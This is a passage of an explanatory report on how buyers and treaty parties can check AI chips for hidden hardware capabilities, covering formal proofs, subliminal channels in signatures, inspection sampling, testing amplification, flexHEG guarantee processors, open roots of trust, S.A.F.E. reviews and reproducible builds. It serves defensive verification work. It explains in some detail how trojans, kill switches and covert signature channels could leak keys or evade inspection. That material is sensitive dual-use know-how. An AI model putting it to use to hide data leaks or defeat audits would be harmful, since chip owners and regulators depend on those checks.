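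Meza and Kastner mapped 11,579 registers and 32,084 connections along which information might flow, then simulated one of OpenTitan's routine tests. Of the 19 outputs they list, six have no path from the key in the design source, so information from the key cannot reach them in the design as written. Two have a path that the simulation never activated, though another test might. Information from the key reached the other eleven during the simulation.

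A marker shows only that the key influenced an output. An encrypted value depends on its key by design, and someone reading it may be unable to recover that key. But the controller had a real weakness, which Kastner Research Group's *Putting a Name to a Face* places in a cipher unit. The group's report led to a new entry in MITRE's public catalogue of weaknesses, covering hardware that exposes intermediate results of encryption. According to IEEE Computer Society's *OpenTitan Security Verification* (2025), the researchers sent OpenTitan a proposed fix and the project issued a patch. Nothing suggests that anyone planted the leak, but the technique would have found a deliberate one just as well, provided that a simulated test activated it.

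*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) goes further, with a full proof for a simple processor that guesses which instructions come next and handles interrupts. The proof uses Rocq, a program that checks every logical step. It shows that, for all programs and inputs, the processor's inputs and outputs match its specification, and its cycle-by-cycle timing depends only on a published list of information, such as memory addresses. A program that keeps its secrets out of that list cannot leak them through timing, even by a route no one has discovered yet.

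The proof by Lau and colleagues comes close to showing what the buyer wants to know, that a circuit does what its specification describes and nothing else. But it covers a processor that has a minimal instruction set and runs one thread at a time. It excludes power consumption, timing within a cycle and physical access, and Lau and colleagues do not yet know how to extend it to modules that run on different clocks.

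### What lies outside the proof

Arms control engineers also want to verify that the code in an inspection device does what it should, "no more and no less" (Whyatt, Powers and colleagues, 2024, *Formal Methods for Provably Secure Software and Firmware*). Proving "no more" requires a complete specification. But if the specification includes a shutdown command that the buyer has overlooked, a chip with that command passes verification.

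Leaving out a rule can also let a flaw go undetected. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the firmware of Caliptra, an open root of trust for data-centre chips, accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender had permission. Nothing crashed, and the behaviour was wrong only because it broke a rule about who may send which commands. When MacDonald and colleagues gave AI agents such rules, the agents found 64 previously unknown security bugs in Caliptra and two other open projects, all in code that earlier reviewers could have read.

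Proofs are also hard to scale to industrial circuits. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) lists three reasons: the number of possible states grows very quickly, good properties take a lot of work to write, and many methods need a trusted reference that may not exist. A realistic plan would be to prove properties of only the governance mechanism and the data paths around it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, likewise consider firmware and the logic of a small security processor good candidates for verification, and physical tamper protection a poor one. But proving the licence block correct would not rule out a trigger in the arithmetic units next to it.

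The proof also depends on software that can have bugs, including the solver and the tools that turn the design source into a layout. Engineers can check the layout against the source, but that check also relies on software. Neither the proof nor the layout check covers what the foundry does afterwards.

OpenTitan shows why verifying a chip's source code does not fully verify the finished chip. According to OpenTitan's documentation, its open memory controller sits on top of a proprietary memory block, which each chip maker has to supply and which has its own debugging interface. A proof about the controller must assume that this block behaves as specified. Jacob Kabakci's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* reports that laboratory tests of OpenTitan silicon by the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC led to several hardening measures.

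### Messages hidden in permitted reports

An ordinary proof of correctness would allow a design to leak secrets through choices the specification leaves open. For example, a specification may let a processor respond to an interrupt either immediately or a little later. A design that responds immediately when a secret bit is 1 and waits when it is 0 always meets the specification but still reveals the bit. Lau and colleagues therefore also had to prove that no such choice depends on a secret.

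The same problem came up earlier in arms control. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, recalls that in 1978 the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Each silo would send a report with a signature that the Soviets could verify and the Americans could not forge. ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) adds that a sealed unit in each silo would contain a Soviet-built cryptographic module.

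Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, realised that the module could encode extra information in its signatures. Ten extra bits can identify one silo among a thousand. According to ScienceBlogs, the National Security Agency accepted the theory but thought the trick would be easy to prevent. The United States dropped the system because of its cost. Some of the history is uncertain, including which missile and treaty were involved, but the cryptographic point does not depend on those details.

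Simmons's work on hidden messages was classified, so in 1983 he published it as a puzzle about two prisoners whose letters pass through a warden. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, call the puzzle a ruse to get academics to study treaty verification. An AI chip's owner is in the warden's position and can read every report from the chip without seeing the second message inside it.

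The trick works because many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, which gives every message an enormous number of valid signatures. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) analysed two such schemes, one of them an ancestor of signatures still in wide use. In both, a signed message is three times as long as the message alone. A third of the bits carry the message, the equivalent of another third protects against forgery, and the rest is spare. The signer can use this spare capacity to send a hidden message by substituting it for the random number. Anyone who also holds the signer's private key can recover the hidden message, while the signature looks normal to everyone else and passes verification. A chip maker that kept a copy of the secret it burned into each chip could read such messages.

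If the hidden function controls only 8 bits of each signature, it could leak a 256-bit encryption key in 256 / 8 = 32 reports. That would take about a month if the chip reports daily, or less than a day and a half if it reports hourly. The owner would see only accurate reports with valid signatures. Simmons later estimated that popular schemes can conceal a couple of hundred bits per signature, in which case two reports would be enough. A whole model is still far too large to leak this way, so the main danger is that someone who already has an encrypted copy of the owner's data could obtain the key.

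The surest remedy is a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message, so the signer has no choice of signature. Some forms of RSA and the newer BLS scheme have this property.

Deterministic signatures give weaker protection. The signer computes the normally random number from the message and the private key by a fixed rule, so a chip that follows the rule produces the same signature each time it signs the same message. The owner can test for this repetition but cannot check the rule itself without the private key. Because other signatures on the message would also be valid, a chip could use a different fixed rule and still pass the test.

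Some protocols need random numbers, such as the nonces in Petrie's licence requests. Here the owner can contribute to the randomness:

1. The chip sends the owner's gateway a commitment, a value that fixes the chip's own random number without revealing it.
2. The owner replies with a second random number.
3. The chip reveals the first number, and the gateway checks it against the commitment.
4. The gateway combines the two numbers into the nonce and sends only the result to the regulator.

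The chip has to commit to its number before it receives the owner's, so it cannot steer the result. It could still abort the exchange whenever the result was unsuitable, which would leak a little information, so the owner should treat repeated failures as a violation. Similar protocols exist for signatures, but there the chip must also prove that it used the agreed number. A counter would be simpler than a random nonce and would leave the chip no choice over the value, but each security block would then need memory that survives a loss of power.

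These remedies cover only the signature and the nonce. The hardware can also hide a message in the last digit of a temperature reading, the order of the fields, or the time it sends a report. A strict format and a gateway that releases reports on a fixed schedule help prevent this.

### How many chips to inspect

A buyer who wants to check the silicon cannot take every chip apart. If a fraction *p* of a large delivery carries a change, and an inspector opens *n* chips chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

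*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 1 per cent of the chips in a delivery have been changed, an inspector who opens 300 chosen at random has a chance of 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95 per cent, of catching the change. For the same chance of catching a change present in one chip in a thousand, the inspector would have to open about 3,000. Finding no changed chips would not mean that the delivery has a 95 per cent probability of being clean.

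Aarne and Petrie apply the same mathematics to a production line. If inspectors examine one device in every thousand, they have a 63 per cent chance of catching an attacker who slips in 1,000 altered devices, but only a 1 per cent chance of catching one who slips in ten. Sampling is therefore a poor defence against a shipper who tampers with a few chips for one customer. Aarne and Petrie also suggest giving each customer a random selection of devices, so that an attacker cannot predict where the altered ones will go.

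When the designer or the foundry has altered every chip, *p* is 1, and a perfect inspection of one chip would reveal the alteration. Real inspections do miss alterations. If each inspection has an independent chance *d* of recognising an altered chip, the chance of finding at least one among *n* inspected chips becomes 1 − (1 − *pd*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and inspecting a few more chips makes up for the errors. But if the method cannot detect a certain kind of alteration, it will miss that alteration on every chip. The table assumes that inspection misses an altered chip half the time.

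| Situation | 1 chip opened | 300 chips opened |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of chips altered, inspection never fails | 1% | 95% |
| 1% altered, inspection misses half at random | 0.5% | 78% |
| All altered, inspection misses half at random | 50% | over 99.9% |
| All altered, even odds that the method is blind to the change | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, inspecting the other 299 chips does not raise the chance of detection. The inspector would do better to open a few chips and examine them with a second method that has different weaknesses. If that method also has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the change, independently of the first, the overall chance of detection rises to 75 per cent. A hidden function that activates only on certain customers' chips may also belong in this row, because the circuit can be present in every chip even if it activates in only a few.

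### Testing amplification

Sampling works because the supplier does not know which chips the inspector will open. *Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) applies the same idea to testing by hiding the number of tests from the supplier, a technique called testing amplification. The method converts any circuit design into a more complex one that gives correct results even if an untrusted factory makes most of it.

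Chakraborty and colleagues summarise a scheme in which the factory makes small circuits and the builder arranges them in *k* groups of three. The builder tests each circuit a random number of times, between 1 and *T*, and then connects them all to a master circuit from a trusted source. The master splits every input into three shares, each of which looks random by itself. The circuits in each group process their shares by multiparty computation, which lets them compute a joint result without any of them receiving the whole input. The master reassembles each group's answer and takes the majority.

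Splitting the input defeats cheat codes, because a secret number sent from outside never reaches an untrusted circuit intact. Running a random number of tests guards against time bombs. A bomb set for a particular count must stay inactive during testing and then go off during the *n* uses that follow. That happens only if testing stops within the last *n* counts before the bomb, which has a probability of at most *n*/*T*. This is roughly why the guarantee requires *n* to stay below *T*/2. Within that limit, the device gives correct answers except with a probability that falls exponentially as *k* grows. Proofs also need checking. Dziembowski and colleagues corrected the statement of their main theorem in 2020, four years after publication.

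Because the method limits how many times a circuit can be used, it suits a signing unit much better than the arithmetic circuits that occupy most of an AI chip. A chip that signs a report every hour for five years produces about 44,000 signatures, so *T* would have to be about 90,000. At a thousand tests a second, testing each circuit would take at most a minute and a half. To cover a year of continuous computation, though, the builder might first have to test each circuit for two years.

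The guarantee also requires the buyer to trust the master circuit, which needs a large supply of random numbers. The untrusted circuits must communicate only through the master, so the proof does not cover a trojan that signals by radio or through its power consumption. Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues built a prototype from several commercial FPGAs (chips whose logic the user configures after purchase) and confirmed that the trusted part can be small.

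An alternative is verifiable computation, in which the untrusted circuit attaches a short proof to every answer and the master checks it. The circuit can be used any number of times, and the master catches every wrong answer. But a trojan can still make the circuit stop answering, so verifiable computation does not protect against a kill switch, whereas testing amplification does for as long as its guarantee lasts.

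Chakraborty and colleagues also propose a much simpler scheme that would work with circuits that have already been made. The master sends the same input to several of 12 identical copies and compares the answers. This catches trojans that err much more often than once in *T* inputs. No scheme of this type can do better, because a chip that misbehaves on one input in *T* has about a 37 per cent chance of passing *T* random tests. The circuit must keep no memory between uses, which rules out a licence counter, and its inputs must be random and independent. If the circuit holds a secret key, the few wrong answers that get through could be enough to leak the key.

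## Open designs and independent reviews

Information-flow tracking, FANCI and most proofs work from the design source, which chip makers normally keep secret. A maker could publish it, or show it in confidence to a reviewer whose conclusions the buyer would have to trust. The data-centre industry already does both, mainly for firmware and small security components.

### What each published layer reveals

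A chip's specification is the maker's own account of what the chip does. Publishing it lets buyers see which functions the maker admits to and gives testers something to compare the chip with, but publication alone doesn't show that the chip matches the specification.

The design source reveals much more than testing the chip from outside. A tester might need centuries to guess a 64-bit trigger, but a reader of the source can see a comparison with an unexplained constant and ask what it is for. The reader can also check whether any path leads from the model's memory to the network port. A careful attacker would disguise the trigger and the path, but would have to fool everyone who read the code.

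The factory that makes a chip never receives the design's source code. Software first translates the code into a network of logic gates, and at this stage engineers add circuits that may not appear in the source code. Scan chains, for example, string a chip's registers together so that the factory can read them out when it looks for defects. Anyone who can switch on the scan chains in a finished chip can read much of its internal state. The layout sent to the factory does include the added circuits, and a laboratory can compare it with the silicon.

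Few designers are free to publish a complete chip layout. Leading foundries supply their standard cells and manufacturing rules under confidentiality agreements. SkyWater, an American foundry, has published its own for a 130-nanometre process, but that technology dates from about 2001 and is far too coarse for an AI accelerator. Memory blocks and analogue circuits usually come from suppliers as finished layouts. The analogue circuits include the high-speed links that carry data off the chip, which are among the parts a buyer would most like to examine. Most design tools are also closed, and a corrupted tool could add a circuit to a clean design.

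Firmware is easier to publish than the chip design because it contains little that belongs to the foundry. Its source code shows which commands the management processors accept and when they halt the chip. The buyer still has to check that the signed program matches the published source, and repeat the check after every update.

### The flexHEG proposal

The flexHEG proposal requires the governance mechanism to be open. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for ARIA, a British government research agency, describes a sealed enclosure that holds an AI chip, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read everything that goes in or out. For example, it could check that a training job stayed below an agreed limit on computation and sign a certificate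 to that effect, without revealing the model or the exact total. It could also enforce rules by blocking work. The owner alone might set those rules, or a group of states might have to agree on them.

Petrie and colleagues consider rival governments that cannot find an inspector they all trust. The guarantee processor would take the inspector's place, so the proposal requires its design to be fully open source and every party to be able to audit it. This makes sense because a device that can read the model, encrypt outgoing data and stop the chip would be very useful to anyone who hid a capability in it.

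*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives specific requirements for trusting such a system. It must contain no back door for secret surveillance or control, third parties must be able to verify that it works as expected, and it must contain no deliberate flaw that would let insiders escape the rules. The last requirement protects the other governments in an agreement from cheating by the chip's owner.

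The AI chip itself could remain closed. In what Petrie and Aarne call the interlock design, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, perhaps because it replaces the network card. To exfiltrate data, a hidden capability in the closed chip would then have to get it past the open processor. This would help protect the buyer against data theft, but not against a kill switch in the closed chip, which can do its damage without sending anything.

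Petrie and Aarne argue that a dedicated guarantee processor can be smaller and simpler than an accelerator, and that its designers can publish its design without revealing the accelerator's secrets. But they also want it to be fast enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 multiprocessors in a Blackwell chip. If that took a 192nd of Blackwell's 208 billion transistors, the processor would need about a billion, or 27,000 times as many as one of Petrie's security blocks. It would no longer be a small chip, although much of it would be repeated arithmetic circuitry, which is quicker to review than its size suggests.

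The mechanism's placement also involves a tradeoff between security and openness. Scattering its blocks through the accelerator, as in Petrie's off-switch design, makes them harder to disable, but Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that deep integration also makes outside audits harder. They suggest keeping the guarantee processor in separate blocks that the maker can publish.

Firmware updates would need auditing too. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor might have to install new firmware every three months or else block the AI chip. Every party would then have three months to examine each version. A buyer whose approval was required could refuse a suspicious update, but its chips would stop working when the deadline passed.

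The complete system remains a proposal in 2026. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite in April 2025 takes high-resolution measurements of power use. These measurements are hard to falsify without altering the hardware and may help identify the type of workload, but a power sensor does much less than a processor that inspects all the data. Petrie and Aarne list a trustworthy guarantee processor and a tamper-evident enclosure as future projects.

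They wanted the technology ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, but they estimate that a version built into the accelerator would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work to when the new chips displace older ones in frontier AI development. A manufacturer that had started when they published would reach that point between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Adding a separate device to existing accelerators would be faster, but an owner could disconnect it more easily.

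### Sealing out the owner

If someone breaks into the flexHEG enclosure, it wipes the secrets inside, including the signing key. It might also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing a large number of tiny fuses. This would deter an owner who wanted to cheat. But the owner may also be a buyer who suspects a hidden capability, and the enclosure would stop them from probing the circuit board or examining a working chip under a microscope.

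Petrie and Aarne propose inspecting other copies of the chip. Auditors would choose chips at random, scan them and compare the scans with the published design. Opening a sealed unit would destroy its keys and might make it unusable, but auditors could still examine most of its circuitry. Sampling can miss a few altered units, so monitoring the supply chain matters too. Petrie and colleagues also want this monitoring to satisfy every party, which might mean letting a rival's inspectors into the factory.

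A weaker enclosure might be enough for some agreements. If the parties only want to verify how chips have been used, the enclosure has to show whether someone has opened it, but it does not have to destroy anything. Petrie and Aarne expect this kind to be easier to build. An owner with a serious suspicion could open a unit in front of the other party's inspectors and lose only that unit's value as evidence.

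Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response's sensors and destruction mechanism entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could use them as a kill switch by sending a remote command. This rule is sensible partly because a reviewer can check the design for any connection between the tamper response and the processor.

Petrie and Aarne offer two ways to reduce reliance on any one factory. One is to run the guarantee logic on an FPGA, whose regular structure may make physical alterations easier to spot. The auditors could also rearrange the logic into equivalent forms, so that an attacker at the factory could not predict which part of the chip would do what. The other is to buy guarantee processors from three manufacturers, run the same instructions on each and accept the majority answer. This would catch a processor that gave wrong answers, but would not necessarily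 stop one that leaked data while answering correctly. It also would not help if all three manufacturers built the same compromised design. Petrie and Aarne warn that using several processors may make it easier for one bad unit to sabotage the AI chip.

The enclosure's design is harder to make public than the processor's. Makers of tamper-resistant hardware often rely on secrecy because physical attackers tend to have the advantage. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale at the highest of the four security levels in FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. They found little public information about how these devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, resist tampering. Nobody has publicly broken the current devices, although someone did break an older IBM model.

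FlexHEG requires an enclosure that everyone can study and that even a state cannot defeat, but the best commercial products are not designed to be open to study. A physically unclonable function, which is a component that derives a key from tiny physical irregularities, might help. In this case the irregularities would be in the enclosure itself, so cutting into it would change the measurements and destroy the key. Because the secret would then lie in the individual unit, the maker could safely publish more of the design.

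### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Open hardware has made more progress in roots of trust. Google and its partners spent seven years developing OpenTitan. The not-for-profit company lowRISC maintains the design. Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026) that a version made by the Taiwanese company Nuvoton was on sale inside Chromebook laptops. According to lowRISC's *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks*, Google also expected to deploy OpenTitan in its data centres later that year.

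Publication has made it easier for outsiders to examine the chip, but reading the code is not enough to judge how well the chip resists physical attack. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* announces that the institute, whose laboratory tests contributed to several hardening measures, has formally joined the project as a testing partner. This gives the testers good access but makes them somewhat less independent of the project.

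Caliptra is a block of circuitry that chip designers can copy into their own products. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project, and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) lists processors, GPUs and storage drives as targets for the block. The specification, design source and firmware are all public, and some of the circuitry comes from OpenTitan. Partha Ranganathan of Google said in Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip* that the partners wanted a block "all of us can trust" across many different chips. Anyone can use Caliptra or contribute to it, but the four founding companies decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. A Chinese buyer could therefore inspect the published design but would have no vote on these decisions.

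It is not clear whether any AI accelerator on sale contains Caliptra or OpenTitan. Nvidia and AMD help run Caliptra, but this does not mean that any particular chip includes it. Nvidia announced the H100 before the partners made Caliptra public in October 2022, and the H100 relies on Nvidia's own security processors. The nearest case for OpenTitan may be Rivos, a start-up that has worked on AI server chips. According to OpenTitan's timeline, in October 2025 Rivos loaded the initial secrets into a root of trust based on Darjeeling, a version of OpenTitan built into larger chips. But the timeline lists the March 2026 Chromebooks as the first production deployment.

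An accelerator with Caliptra would still be mostly closed. The buyer could read the circuitry and code that measure the firmware and sign the attestation, and so would have less need to trust the maker's own root of trust. But a correct measurement of secret firmware only identifies the firmware, without showing what it does. The buyer would also have to know that the maker had copied Caliptra faithfully and connected it properly. Tetrel's *Open Compute Project* describes audits for this purpose, which companies undergo to use the Caliptra trademark.

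### How a S.A.F.E. review works

If a maker will not publish its firmware, a buyer may be able to rely on an outside review. The Open Compute Project, an industry consortium for data-centre hardware, runs a programme for such reviews called S.A.F.E. The consortium's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) sets out the rules. The programme lets several customers rely on one review of a device, where previously each large cloud company might have commissioned its own audit.

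A technical committee approves the reviewers, giving most weight to their sample reports. These must show that a reviewer can find vulnerabilities and can also explain why one probably does not exist. The Open Compute Project notes that the second task takes significantly more work. For the same reason, a buyer finds it hard to establish that a chip does only what its maker declared. New reviewers serve a year's probation, and the committee must then renew its approval every one to three years. It can withdraw approval if, for example, a reviewer loses control of a signing key. A company must not control the firm that reviews it, and reviewers must not have ties to firms that sell vulnerabilities.

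The device maker chooses an approved reviewer, and together they agree what the review will cover. They start from a threat model, a document that lists what the device must protect, who might attack it, what those attackers can do and which interfaces they could use. If the maker has no threat model, the reviewer writes one. The review then follows one or more of three scopes, each of which adds harder attacks:

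- Scope 1 covers the firmware and the device's architecture. Reviewers read the source code, mostly by hand, looking for ways around secure boot, passwords or keys written into the code, leftover debugging access and programming errors.
- Scope 2 adds the boundaries between parts of the device, such as those between a security processor and the rest of the chip.
- Scope 3 adds physical attacks, including deliberate electrical faults and the extraction of secrets from power consumption.

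*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) gives examples from NCC Group, one of the approved firms. In one device, the firm's reviewers found an unclear boundary between the main system and a new protected environment, which could have let one side attack the other. In another, they injected faults into the main chip and quickly showed that an attacker could plausibly bypass the firmware checks.

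These reviews examine firmware more thoroughly than circuitry. Even for scope 3, IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) says only that reviewers should "ideally" examine the design source. IOActive helped write the requirements for reviewers, so it probably understands them correctly. A trojan in the arithmetic units could easily fall outside even a properly conducted review.

After the maker has had a chance to fix the problems, the reviewer checks the fixes and writes two reports. The detailed report goes to the maker, usually under a confidentiality agreement. The short report is a signed file that names the device, gives the hash of the exact firmware, summarises the scope of the review, and lists the vulnerabilities and their severity scores. A buyer can compare this hash with the one in the chip's attestation report to confirm that the chip is running the version the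 reviewer named.

Kondziela and colleagues explain that the reviewer provides assurance only that a review took place by a common method. The reviewer does not pass or fail the device. The maker decides whether to publish the short report, but must publish it to claim S.A.F.E. endorsement. It can also delay publication or leave out findings that need more time to fix, typically for up to 90 days. The reviewer can refuse to issue the report if the maker has not supplied enough information.

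### The S.O.L.I.D. requirements

In January 2026 the Open Compute Project added S.O.L.I.D., a list of properties that data-centre devices should have. The properties, set out in *Requirements* (Hummel, 2026), include a S.A.F.E. review of the product's design and source code, with a short published report. A product may still have known vulnerabilities. Makers declare their own compliance, and reviewers check these declarations during a S.A.F.E. assessment, according to Tetrel.

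Several of the requirements would make hidden capabilities harder to build or use. Makers must remove physical interfaces that the product does not need, and remove or permanently disable unneeded software interfaces. If someone turns on a debugging feature that could expose confidential data, the device's firmware measurement must show that the feature is on. Makers must also build temperature and power limits into the hardware, so that an attacker who controls the software cannot physically destroy the machine.

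Hummel also prefers, but does not require, firmware that both the maker and the customer must sign. This would be especially valuable to a foreign buyer, because a government could order the maker to sign a malicious update, but the update would not run until the buyer signed it too. Hummel would like makers to keep a public log of the firmware they sign, which would make it harder to send a special version to one customer unnoticed.

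Other requirements suit cloud companies more than they suit a suspicious buyer. All firmware except the unchangeable first stage must be updatable without physical access. This lets operators repair thousands of machines quickly, but it also leaves a way to alter them remotely. Devices must also have an easy way to erase all their secret keys when the owner retires them, which would work much like a kill switch if someone else could trigger it.

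S.O.L.I.D. does not require accelerator makers to use an open root of trust. Hummel names Caliptra as the preferred choice in the rules for complete platforms, such as servers. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, those rules apply to an accelerator only if it is a standalone product.

### What makers have published

When the programme started, Open Compute Project named AMD, Intel and the memory maker SK Hynix as participants. In *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*, a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, Bryankel (2023) reported that AMD was among the first companies to "prototype publishing" a short audit and had chosen the MI300X line, a competitor to the H100, for it. The post gave no findings, so it is evidence that AMD was willing to try the process but provides little evidence about the chip.

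The clearer examples come from the equipment around AI chips. SK Hynix published a short audit of a storage drive, and the public report that IOActive links to for that product family covers threat modelling. AMI, which makes server firmware, published reports on two of its products in 2024, including one for baseboard management controllers. A hidden function in that firmware could help an attacker, but reviewing the firmware cannot rule out hidden functions in the server's GPUs.

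Audits do find serious problems in accelerators. AMD (2026) disclosed in May that audits and outside reports had uncovered vulnerabilities in its graphics and data-centre products. One, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, could have let a customer's virtual machine reach the image-decoding circuits assigned to another customer, and perhaps read or change that customer's data. It is unclear whether any of the audits were S.A.F.E. reviews, and nothing in the description suggests that anyone planted the flaw.

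### Flaws or deliberate concealment

S.A.F.E. reviewers look mainly for flaws that an outside attacker could exploit. They may also find back doors, since a secret password in the source code looks the same whether an engineer left it there by accident or on purpose. Under scope 1, reviewers are also supposed to describe sensitive functions even when they work correctly, including remote updates, remote control, debugging features and commands that require no authentication. These descriptions come even closer to what a buyer of a governed chip wants.

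But the buyer may never see this description. The published report has to list vulnerabilities, and a remote shutdown that works as the maker intended may not count as one. A review of a governance mechanism should therefore also publish the list of sensitive functions, with every condition that halts the chip and the name of whoever can trigger it. This would be a modest change to the report and would expose much less of the maker's design than publishing the source.

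Even an improved S.A.F.E. review depends on what the maker hands over, so it is weakest against a dishonest maker. If a rogue engineer or a supplier planted a hidden capability without the maker's knowledge, the maker has good reason to cooperate, and the reviewer has a fair chance of finding it. If the maker planted it, or a government ordered the maker to, the reviewer may receive source code with that part removed. The firmware hash in the report protects against this only if someone has also confirmed that the reviewed source code produces that firmware.

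### Secrets, attackers and AI reviewers

Chip makers object that publishing a design would help competitors. That objection is strong for a whole accelerator but weak for a licence checker or a root of trust, which does little to make one AI chip faster than another. Caliptra's four founders include direct competitors, and they share its design. S.A.F.E. addresses the objection by letting reviewers read closed code in confidence, but the buyer then has to trust the reviewer's honesty and skill. A government that distrusts an American chip maker may not trust an American reviewer much more.

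Openness may also help attackers find mistakes. Cryptographers have long answered that a system should stay secure even when everything except the key is public, because designs leak and attackers can take products apart. This argument is convincing for signature checks but less so for enclosures, where knowing a sensor's position may help an attacker avoid it. Mistakes in circuits or read-only code are also harder to fix than mistakes in firmware, because they remain in every chip already sold. Makers would therefore benefit from inviting reviewers in before manufacturing begins, as the S.A.F.E. framework recommends.

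AI has increased both the benefits and the risks of openness. An attacker could have run agents like those of MacDonald and colleagues on Caliptra's public code and found the same bugs. The researchers' results do not show how well AI models detect planted changes, because the bugs were mistakes that nobody had tried to disguise. To test models on this harder task, researchers would have to hide trojans in some designs, leave others clean, and count the misses and false alarms.

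Even an unreliable model could save human reviewers a lot of work. Suppose one of a design's 1,000 blocks contains a trojan, and a model flags 90 per cent of altered blocks and 2 per cent of clean ones. Reviewers would then have about 21 blocks to examine closely, with a one-in-ten chance that the trojan was not among them. The risk would be higher if the attacker had access to the same model and could revise the trojan until the model stopped flagging it. A buyer should therefore use several models, including at least one that the chip's designer cannot test against.

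## Rebuilding firmware from source code

A chip runs a firmware image, a file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code. However carefully a person or an AI model reads the source, the maker could have shown them clean source and shipped an image built from something else. The short report from a S.A.F.E. review gives the hash of the shipped image, but nobody can recover the source from a hash.

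To check that shipped firmware matches its source code, someone other than the maker can compile the source and compare the result with the shipped image. This requires a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source gets a bit-for-bit identical program.

### The check step by step

1. The buyer obtains the source for the exact firmware version on the chip, including outside libraries, configuration files and the scripts that control the build.
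2. The buyer installs the same tools as the maker, with the same settings. These include the compiler and the linker, which joins the compiled pieces. The maker could supply a ready-made virtual machine, but a recipe for assembling one from public parts gives the buyer less to take on trust.
3. The buyer compiles the source on a computer with no network connection, so that the build cannot fetch anything missing from the list. Ideally, several organisations that distrust one another do this separately.
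4. The buyer compares the hash of the result with the hash of the shipped image.
5. The buyer requests a fresh attestation report from the chip and checks that the firmware hash in it matches.

A buyer who has rebuilt the firmware can calculate the expected hash without relying on the maker's list. If the chip's reported hash matches it, the chip is reporting that it runs the code the reviewers read. The maker must document exactly which bytes the chip measures, because it may not measure the whole file.

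### What breaks a match

If one byte of the rebuilt image differs from the original, the hash changes completely, so comparing hashes doesn't show where the difference is or whether it matters. First attempts often fail to produce a match for mundane reasons.

| What differs | How it changes the image | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the build | The compiler writes the date into a version label | Use a fixed date, such as that of the last change to the source |
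| Folder names | Error messages and debugging data include the path to the source | Build in an agreed folder, or have the compiler replace the path |
| Order of work | A parallel build compiles many files at once, and a careless script joins them as they finish | Sort the files before joining them |
| Random numbers | Some tools use them to name or arrange internal items | Give the tool a fixed starting value |
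| Machine settings | Language, time zone or leftover files affect the output | Start from a clean machine with listed settings |
| Signature | Only the maker has the signing key | Compare the image without its signature |

A neater way to handle the signature is to copy it from the shipped image onto the rebuilt one. If the signature verifies, every byte it covers is the same in both images.

Encryption is a harder obstacle, because the buyer can't compare an encrypted image with the rebuilt one unless the maker supplies the decryption key or a decrypted copy. Attestation can help if the chip measures the code after decrypting it.

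Explaining the last few differences in a rebuilt firmware image without removing them is risky, because even one changed bit can create a vulnerability. On ordinary Intel and AMD processors, the short instructions for "jump if greater" and "jump if greater or equal" differ by a single bit. Changing that bit could turn a correct length check into one that lets an attacker write past the end of a block of memory. Tools such as diffoscope, which unpacks two files and shows where they differ, make it easier to account for every remaining difference.

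### A corrupted compiler

A match would not expose a back door that the compiler inserted. If the maker and the buyer use the same corrupted compiler, they will get the same corrupted image. Ken Thompson described the classic version of this attack in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Thompson's attacker changes a compiler's source in two ways. One change makes the compiler recognise the program that checks passwords and add a back door to it. The other makes it recognise its own source code and add both changes to the new compiler. The attacker compiles this source once, then deletes both changes from it. Anyone who later uses the corrupted compiler to build a new one from the clean source will get another corrupted compiler, and reading the source will not reveal the problem.

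David A. Wheeler proposed a reply in 2005, called diverse double-compiling, and proved its correctness in a 2009 dissertation. Let *s* be the compiler's source code, *A* the suspect compiler, and *T* a second compiler from an unrelated supplier. Write *A*(*s*) for the program that *A* produces from *s*. An honest *A* with a reproducible build should reproduce itself, so that *A*(*s*) = *A*. The tester then does the following:

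1. Compile the source with the second compiler to get *X* = *T*(*s*).
2. Compile the same source with the result to get *Y* = *X*(*s*).
3. Compare *Y* with *A*.

*X* and *A* will contain different machine instructions because different compilers translated them. But if neither has been tampered with, both implement the same source code and must produce the same output from the same input, so *Y* will equal *A* exactly. If *A* contains Thompson's attack and *T* does not, *Y* will not contain the attack and so will differ from *A*.

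The second compiler can be slow or faulty, provided that it translates this source correctly and does not contain the same attack. To evade the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, and the tester can make that harder by repeating the test with a third compiler. A match still shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so a back door in the source would appear in both builds.

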